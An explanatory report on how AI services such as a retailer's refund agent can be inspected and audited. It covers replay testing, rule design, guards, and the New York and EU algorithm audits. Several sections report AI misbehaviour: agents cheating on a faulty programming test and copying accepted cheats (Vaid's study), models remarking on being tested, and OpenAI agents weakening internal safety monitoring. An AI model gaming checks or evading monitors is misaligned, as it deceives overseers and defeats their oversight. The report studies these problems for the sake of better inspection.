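US federal agencies that test employees for drugs must include blind samples, generally at least 3% of those they send to laboratories. The Department of Transportation used to require them from larger private employers, but ended that requirement in 2018 to reduce the burden. Like any sampling, blind testing can miss very rare failures. Inspectors also can't ethically use it where a wrong action would do serious harm, such as sending an ambulance to an invented emergency.

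### Review of real past cases

Reading completed cases from the log avoids the problem of artificial requests, but the log covers only versions already in use. To assess a new model before release, a company can replay old cases with it.

OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, partly by running code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace. A monitoring system then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Ratings of 3 or more cover acts such as deleting stored data without approval. The system gave such ratings to 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

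The replays were fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the original from two versions chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. But remarks about being tested were far more common from GPT-6 Astra in the replays than from the various models in the original tasks. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative than this comparison, since a different mix of models produced the original traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol made such remarks less often than Astra in the same replays, which suggests that the model accounts for part of the gap, but the simulation may account for the rest.

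OpenAI found 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for the other model across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after removing the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but awareness that the models did not voice still could. The monitor also relied partly on the models' written reasoning.

For the refund agent, replay would require little computing, but people would have to judge any decisions that differed from the old ones. Privacy is a harder problem because the old cases are real conversations, which the retailer would have to keep long enough to use and perhaps show to an outside inspector. OpenAI used its employees' work, which limited customers' exposure but, as the company acknowledges, made the result less applicable to customers. Replay also stops at the point where the new model's actions would have changed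 what happened next. If the old agent asked for a photograph of the kettle and the new one does not, the rest of the old conversation no longer fits. Old cases also don't cover uses that customers have not thought of yet.

### Checks on outcomes

Road tests measure a car's exhaust emissions, whatever its software is doing. Similarly, a refund inspector can check what happened to customers without examining how the agent behaved. She might draw 500 refused requests at random, ask those customers for photographs and receipts, and have a person decide each claim again. The agent decided these claims before she chose them, so it cannot respond to her choice.

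At 20 minutes each, 500 cases would take about 167 hours, and some customers would never reply. If those with the strongest claims were more likely to reply, she would overestimate the share of wrongful refusals. Some outcomes also take months or years to appear.

Following up outcomes can require more personal data than reading the log, because the inspector has to identify people and often combine records from several organisations. For example, some cities measure exhaust with roadside sensors and photograph number plates to identify each car's make and age. For refunds, the retailer could contact the customers itself and give the inspector only the evidence, but it could then leave out unfavourable cases unless she had chosen the sample.

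An outcome check finds a harm only after it has happened, and it may not show whether the model, a filter or a tool caused it. The inspector would need the log to find that out.

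## Where do fixed rules fail for systems whose behaviour is not fixed?

An inspector needs a requirement to judge results against, whether she reads logs, sends disguised requests or follows up with customers who were refused. Fuel pump inspectors can use a rule written years earlier, because a pump has one job and only a few ways of doing it badly. An AI service can face situations that the rule's author never considered, and it can satisfy a rule's wording without achieving its purpose.

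### Three kinds of rule

A regulator, or a retailer writing its own policy, can prescribe an action, set a result, or require an organisation to plan for and manage its own risks. Lawyers call the last of these management-based regulation. The refund agent could break down under any of them:

| Kind of rule | Example for the refund agent | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes an action | Look up the delivery date and refuse any request made more than 30 days later | On day 40, the manufacturer recalls the kettle because it can catch fire |
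| Sets a result | No more than 0.1% of decisions may break the refund policy | The agent wrongly refuses all 100 customers a day who write in Portuguese, and gets everything else right |
| Requires management | List the ways the agent could harm customers, plan how to prevent them, and review the plan every three months | The retailer rates wrongful refusals as a low risk because few customers complain, and nobody looks for them |

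The action rule is the easiest to inspect, since the log records whether the agent looked up the date and what it did next. But an agent that follows the rule will refuse to refund a dangerous kettle.

A rule about results lets the retailer decide how to achieve them. In the example, 100 failures among 100,000 requests is exactly 0.1%, so the agent passes while failing every Portuguese speaker. The regulator could set a separate limit for each language, but inspection would cost much more. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 0.1% in each of 20 languages takes 60,000 cases without a failure, compared with 3,000 for a single overall limit. Customers also differ in many ways besides language.

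A management rule can cover any risk, including ones the regulator has never heard of. It is weak because the retailer, which saves money on every wrongful refusal, decides what goes into the plan.

### Cases the rule did not foresee

An employee faced with the recalled kettle would probably ask a manager. The agent might also ask, apply the 30-day rule literally, or make up an exception. It can also misjudge what an instruction permits. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

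Writing another rule for each surprise can create conflicts between rules. Developers of expert systems, a type of AI popular in the 1980s, tried to capture whole fields of knowledge as collections of rules. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one reason these systems declined, which is that rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete as a set. Suppose the retailer tells the agent always to refund recalled goods and never to refund an account flagged for fraud. The two rules conflict when a flagged customer returns a recalled kettle. A policy with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs to check for such conflicts.

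The retailer could instead tell the agent to pass to a person any case the rules don't cover. This helps only when the agent identifies the case as unusual. The recalled kettle looks like an ordinary late return unless the agent has information about the recall.

### Measures that a service can meet without their purpose

Rules often replace a purpose that is hard to measure with something easier to measure. A regulator who wants to prevent racial discrimination might forbid developers to give a model any data on race. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the model may still learn to discriminate from other data that correlate with race, such as postal codes. The ban could make matters worse if it stops developers from checking for discrimination. An employer can likewise satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that compares groups' selection rates,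 while choosing badly within every group.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more direct check, running the same case again with a different race or gender and comparing the decisions. An inspector could resend a refund request with only the customer's name changed. If the decisions differ, and differ again when she repeats the pair, that is good evidence of a problem. Identical decisions are weaker evidence of fairness, because the agent might be responding to the customer's address or style of writing instead.

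*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what AI agents do when a measure conflicts with its purpose. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Each agent was instructed not to bypass tests or write code that treated the test inputs specially, and to stop and explain why if it could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, making its program return the wrong answer for the input used in the faulty test.

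Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then found that agents cheated far more often when told, in one additional sentence, that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams without it. The sentence accurately described the system and left the ban on cheating in place. A retailer could cause a similar problem by telling its refund agent that the audit counts only how many claims have a photograph attached.

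### Harm from parts that each follow their rules

A service can also do harm even when every part of it meets its own requirement. Suppose the retailer's fraud filter closes any account that sends more than three refund requests in a month, and the agent must ask the customer for a new request with a clearer photograph whenever the damage isn't visible. A customer with a poor camera submits four requests in a month, and the filter closes her account. An inspector who tested the filter and the agent separately would find nothing wrong with either.

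*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises AI regulation for overlooking such effects. Regulators commonly treat risk as a property of a single system and assume the technology is otherwise stable.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how components can fail together. An Uber test car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her soon afterwards. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, so it never predicted where she was heading. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. The method of combining the sensors was itself poor, and a careful inspection of it might have exposed the fault,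 so the case is not a pure example of harm from interaction. But a test of whether the sensors could detect a pedestrian would have missed the fault.

### How cheating spread between AI agents

Vaid mainly studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. The full study had 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most of these experiments, software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected otherwise.

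| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat used one themselves. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. An auditor who corrects a record therefore can't assume that other agents will stop copying the cheat.

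Timing also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% cheated if it was already marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

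The evidence that an accepted cheat causes copying is strong, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. The effect varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in a refund department.

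The agents that cheated broke an explicit rule, unlike the fraud filter and refund agent in the earlier example. But the automatic checker and the shared record worked as designed, and an inspector who tested the model alone would have expected a failure rate of about 7%. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see others' graded work, and marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If the retailer's refund agents can read each other's past decisions, an inspector should test them with that access switched on.

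### When a rule decides whom to inspect

Rules can also restrict inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. For one group of industrial plants, they doubled the rate of inspection and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Among other plants, the regulator continued to choose which ones to inspect.

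The extra inspections increased compliance only slightly. The researchers suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong plants, since random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator assigned. They modelled the regulator's choices using the experiment's data. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations with this model, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

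The threefold difference is an estimate from a model, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits achieved little. The regulator's information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The study therefore supports letting inspectors use what they know, even when their information is limited.

In California, by contrast, random inspections reduced workplace injuries. The results are compatible because the comparison workplaces in California were not inspected, whereas the Indian regulator was already visiting the plants it was most concerned about.

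Random selection still gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and leaves less room for favouritism. Inspectors' incentives also matter. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, changing how auditors were paid changed what they reported. An inspector with time for 3,000 refund decisions could draw 1,000 at random and choose the other 2,000 herself, perhaps after noticing complaints about one brand of kettle. If the random cases were all correct, she could say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate was below 0.3%, and still have most of her time to follow up suspicions.

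### The case for management-based regulation

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules to be the main form of regulation. Fixed rules need a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI companies sell products for very different purposes, and often know much more about them than regulators do. Their article's title contrasts a guardrail, which stays in one place and needs no attention, with a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but works only while somebody holds it.

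In practice, a company would have to do the following:

1. Document what the system is for and how it could fail or cause harm.
2. Adopt procedures to reduce those risks, such as having people attack the system to find its weaknesses.
3. Monitor the system in use and collect reports of harm.
4. Change the procedures when they prove inadequate, and record the changes.
5. Let regulators or outside auditors examine the plan and the evidence that staff follow it.

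For the refund agent, such a system could catch problems that no rule covered. If Portuguese-speaking customers began to complain, the retailer would have to investigate, even if the agent's overall failure rate was within the limit. The EU's AI Act similarly requires risk management throughout the life of a high-risk system.

Evidence from other fields makes it plausible that compulsory planning can reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan for preventing it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. These studies don't show that compulsory planning works better than a well-chosen fixed rule, or that it would work as well for AI, where a company may find it much harder to measure the harm.

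Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for specific risks with a known remedy. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. A car's braking system should pass the standard braking test, whether or not it uses AI. But they would also require a company to look for risks that such rules don't cover.

### When the audit becomes a ritual

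Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that auditors were increasingly examining organisations' own systems of control instead of the work itself. He warned that organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can check, and that the audit can then become a ritual that reassures the public without revealing much about the quality of the work.

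The auditor might ask for the refund agent's risk plan, the minutes of four quarterly meetings and a list of trained staff. The retailer could supply all of them even if the meetings lasted ten minutes and nobody read any refused requests. Knight Capital similarly had a completed review and a signed certificate when its trading software failed.

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions", and they conclude that some form of auditing is necessary. Their answer is incomplete because Power's objection applies to auditing too, and what an auditor examines matters more than whether an audit takes place.

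An empty procedure is harder to disguise when the auditor starts from events the retailer did not select. She could take 50 complaints from the customer service inbox and check whether anyone investigated each one, found a cause and changed the agent's instructions as a result. She could also have someone insert a known fault into a test copy of the agent, then see whether the staff's usual checks find it. A retailer with perfect paperwork could still fail either test, because both check whether the procedure works.

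### Limits on what the agent can do

A management plan depends on people noticing problems and acting on them. Fixed rules have a considerable advantage over such a plan because they can restrict what a service is able to do even when nobody can predict its behaviour.

Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. Engineers cannot get this for modern AI, so under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, they should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they do understand, called guards. For example, an AI system can fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks its position. If the aircraft approaches the edge of its permitted airspace, conventional software takes control, regardless of why the AI chose that course.

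Simple components are easier to assure partly because engineers can reason about their design as well as test them. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of lasting another *n* hours. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which would take more than 100,000 years to demonstrate by testing a single aircraft. But if engineers already have strong grounds to believe that a component contains no dangerous fault, *n* hours without a failure can justify confidence in roughly another 10*n*. Engineers can have such grounds for a short piece of payment software, but not for a language model.

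The retailer could build these limits into its payment software:

- The order must exist, and the customer must have paid for it.
- Total refunds for an order cannot exceed the price paid.
- Money can go only to the card or account that paid.
- If refunds for one order would exceed $100 in total, a person must approve the payment.

If a dishonest customer persuades the agent to refund $1,000 for a $40 kettle, the software will pay no more than $40, and only once. The approval threshold applies to the total for an order because otherwise the agent could split a $300 refund into three payments of $100.

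An inspector can test these limits by attempting refunds of $100 and $101, two $60 refunds for the same order, and a refund to a different card. She can also read the code. Her conclusion remains valid when the provider changes the model, just as a trading firm's price limit still works when the firm rewrites its algorithm. It also remains valid if the model detects the test, because the model has no part in enforcing the limits.

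These advantages last only if the agent cannot change the limits or bypass them. If the retailer later gives the agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the agent could use it to give away money without going through the payment software. The inspector therefore needs a complete list of the agent's tools and permissions, and a way to learn when the list changes.

Approval by a person is the most expensive limit. If 2% of requests exceed $100, people have to review 2,000 a day, which takes 21 full-time employees at five minutes a case. If the retailer lowers the threshold to $50 and 10% of requests exceed it, the reviews take more than 100 employees. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely.

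Nuclear power stations have a similar problem, since an emergency shutdown is safe but disruptive and costly. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions approach a safety limit, and a third, highly assured system shuts the plant down if both fail. The second system doesn't have to be perfect, because it is mainly there to make shutdowns rare. The retailer could similarly have another model examine large refunds and return weak claims to the agent before they reach a person. If that model made mistakes, the person's approval and the payment limits would still apply.

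### Where limits stop helping

A simple guard can compare an amount with $100, but it can't tell whether a kettle arrived cracked. It would need to interpret a photograph, probably using AI, and the retailer would then have to assure the guard as well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with driverless cars. A guard can check that a planned manoeuvre avoids every object the car has detected, but if the car's AI has missed a pedestrian, the check will approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

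Guards that don't use AI tend to intervene crudely. A car's emergency system may brake hard for an object that the main system has correctly identified as a cardboard box. Similarly, the retailer's $100 threshold delays every honest customer who returns an expensive item. Raising the threshold would reduce these delays but allow larger mistakes.

Engineers can sometimes reduce both problems by limiting the situations in which the AI may act. Driving on a motorway is easier than driving in a city, so a company might seek assurance only for motorways. The retailer could let the agent handle only unopened goods and send all damage claims to human staff. The requests would then have to be sorted correctly, but a menu on the website could sort most of them if customers choose honestly.

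Limits on payments also do nothing for customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. The retailer could prevent these refusals by letting the agent approve requests but never refuse them. But if the agent approves 60% of requests, people would have to decide the other 40,000 a day, which would take more than 400 full-time employees. A cheaper rule would give every refused customer the right to appeal to a person. If 5% did so, 21 employees could handle the appeals, but wrongly refused customers who didn't appeal would still lose their money.

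General-purpose assistants are the hardest to limit in this way, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which may come from someone improving an essay in their second language or from someone disguising plagiarism. The guard may be unable to distinguish the two. They recommend that developers of general-purpose models let other companies add limits suited to each application. A retailer can limit refunds because they pass through its payment software. But when a user asks an assistant whether to stop taking a medicine, the answer itself can cause the harm, and there is no later payment for a guard to block.

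## What have the first compulsory audits of algorithms found?

New York City and the European Union both make some companies pay for a yearly audit of their algorithms and publish the results. New York's Local Law 144 applies to hiring software, and the action it prescribes is the audit itself. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly requires the largest online platforms and search engines to manage their own risks, and an outside auditor checks whether they do. The first New York audits date from 2023 and the first EU ones from 2024.

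### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion, such as a program that scores CVs. Employers may not use such a tool in New York City unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of it on its website.

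The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 800 women and passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women to the next stage.

1. The selection rate is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% for men and 180 ÷ 800 = 22.5% for women.
2. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. For women it is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75.
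3. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool falls short. It would have reached 0.8 by selecting another 12 women.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

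If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

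### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the audits and notices in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

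The other 373 employers, which had no visible audit, may not have broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private. It could also have sent its notices directly to applicants, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

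The uncertainty comes largely from how the law defines the tools it covers. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not, depending on how their managers use the scores. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

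Employers may also publish mainly good results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have an incentive to do so. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published low ratio could help an applicant win a discrimination case.

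The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the share with audits may be different for, say, warehouse jobs.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

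This is compatible with the earlier count of 9 in 386, because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of including at least one that low. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

The reported ratios are often unreliable because applicants can decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several for most. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio 0.6. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be about 1.27.

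Using such extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%. Both figures show that a reported ratio of 0.9 can be weak evidence of the true ratio, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool's real effects. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In some cases the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to give every group similar results whatever the tool does. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its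 own applicants, and readers usually cannot tell when this has happened.

Despite these gaps, one auditor stated that tools had "passed" when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

### Auditors without data

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law during its first six months. The auditors had great difficulty getting data. The law places its duties on the employer, but another company usually built the tool and holds much of the information that an auditor needs. New York put the duties on employers mainly because many of the companies that build the tools are outside its jurisdiction.

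The researchers also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The final definition covers only software that sets some of its own weights. The law would therefore not cover a formula in which a manager deliberately gave women a lower weight, although that formula would break other laws.

Local Law 144 gives an auditor who finds bias no power to make the employer correct it. The law's supporters expected publicity to put pressure on employers, because applicants would avoid biased employers and employers would demand fairer tools. Applicants are unlikely to create that pressure if they can't find an audit or can't understand it. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

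### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The city's department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors later checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it seems likely to have missed real breaches.

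The department otherwise relied on complaints, few of which could reach it. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted. A low number of complaints therefore did not show that employers were complying.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, because it sells these audits.

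### What a check of final hires can miss

Even a well-enforced audit can cover the wrong stage of the hiring process. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through several stages at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates, choose a shortlist and send it to the employer. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

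Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
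| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have missed that women were less likely to be considered for better-paid and full-time jobs. The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them from the data.

The study cannot show what caused the gaps, because it had no information on candidates' skills or experience and could not separate the software's effect from staff's choices. A quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender, and the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions, so the hiring figures may also be incomplete.

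An audit under New York's Local Law 144 could have missed these gaps, because it would not have to separate full-time from part-time jobs, or high salaries from low ones. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out audits, argues that such an audit would have found this system non-discriminatory. That goes too far, because a New York audit measures whom the tool selects as well as who gets the job.

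### The EU's yearly platform audits

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. Their obligations range from giving authorities a contact address to assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to public debate. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the platform. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform reports on what it did about them.

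KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG is itself one of the auditors.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
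| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |

The last two rows differ so much because a platform can meet nearly all its obligations and still fail overall. If a platform had 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each, it would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. In 2025 only Stripchat got a fully positive overall opinion, and only Snapchat got a positive one with comments.

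Overall opinions are also inconsistent. In 2025, X (formerly Twitter) received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission was investigating X on so many points. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is modest evidence of better compliance. Four services were new in 2025, and the percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, which are often the most disputed. Some results got worse. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them its decision and how to challenge it. Negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%.

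*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the 2026 reports on December 1, when they were still incomplete and no overall count was available. Some auditors were openly critical. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to introduce site-wide age checks and rated its protection of minors non-compliant for the second year. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

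### How auditors examined the algorithms

Recommendation and advertising systems are the hardest part of a platform to audit. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how the 2024 audits of four platforms handled the same three duties. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
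| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Lacked evidence that the setting worked throughout the year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Stated that the platform classified ages with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Did not examine how TikTok determined age, because of an EU investigation |
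| Use no sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

TikTok's entries look weakest partly because its auditor, KPMG, was frank about what it could not establish. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones on similar or weaker evidence. The study covers only the public versions of four reports, so the auditors may have done more than they disclosed. But if the pattern is general, platforms get worse audit results when their auditors admit what they could not establish.

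None of the advertising checks could establish whether advertisers reached the same people indirectly, through correlated data such as shopping habits.

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found similar weaknesses. EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on other platforms. EY had also agreed with Meta not to interpret the law, so it relied on Facebook's own definitions of words such as "promptly" where they existed.

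Solarova and colleagues recommend testing with simulated users. An auditor could create two accounts that behave identically, one for a 15-year-old and one for a 25-year-old, and record which ads each receives. This examines what the system does instead of how the company describes it, and the two can differ greatly. A study they cite found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented. However, results from simulated users can depend on how long each session lasts and how the auditor sets up the accounts.

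### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data risks but did not provide it.

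X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating them and might reach a different conclusion. For the 2025 audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

BDO was following the guidance of an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The guidance advises auditors in many cases to withhold an opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating it, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. For this reason, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these omissions, and FTI's report on X shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation. The practice continued in 2026, when Deloitte left seven matters out of its audit of the online retailer Shein.

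As a result, the public learns least from the audit where the regulator has the most serious doubts. A platform can also predict which audit firms will withhold an opinion.

X's motive for changing auditors is uncertain, since companies do not always change to find a milder one. The law allows such changes, and some other EU rules require them. AliExpress also changed auditors after the first round, and its auditor in 2026 was FTI, the firm that X had dropped. But X had refused the recommendations before it changed auditors, which makes an innocent motive less convincing.

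### What changed because of the audits?

There is no good evidence that the audits in New York made hiring fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, but it did so to comply with the law, not because of an audit finding. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Researchers also cannot compare hiring before and after the law, because nobody knows which employers use the tools. The clearest improvement was the city's promise to enforce the law better, which followed the Comptroller's audit of the department.

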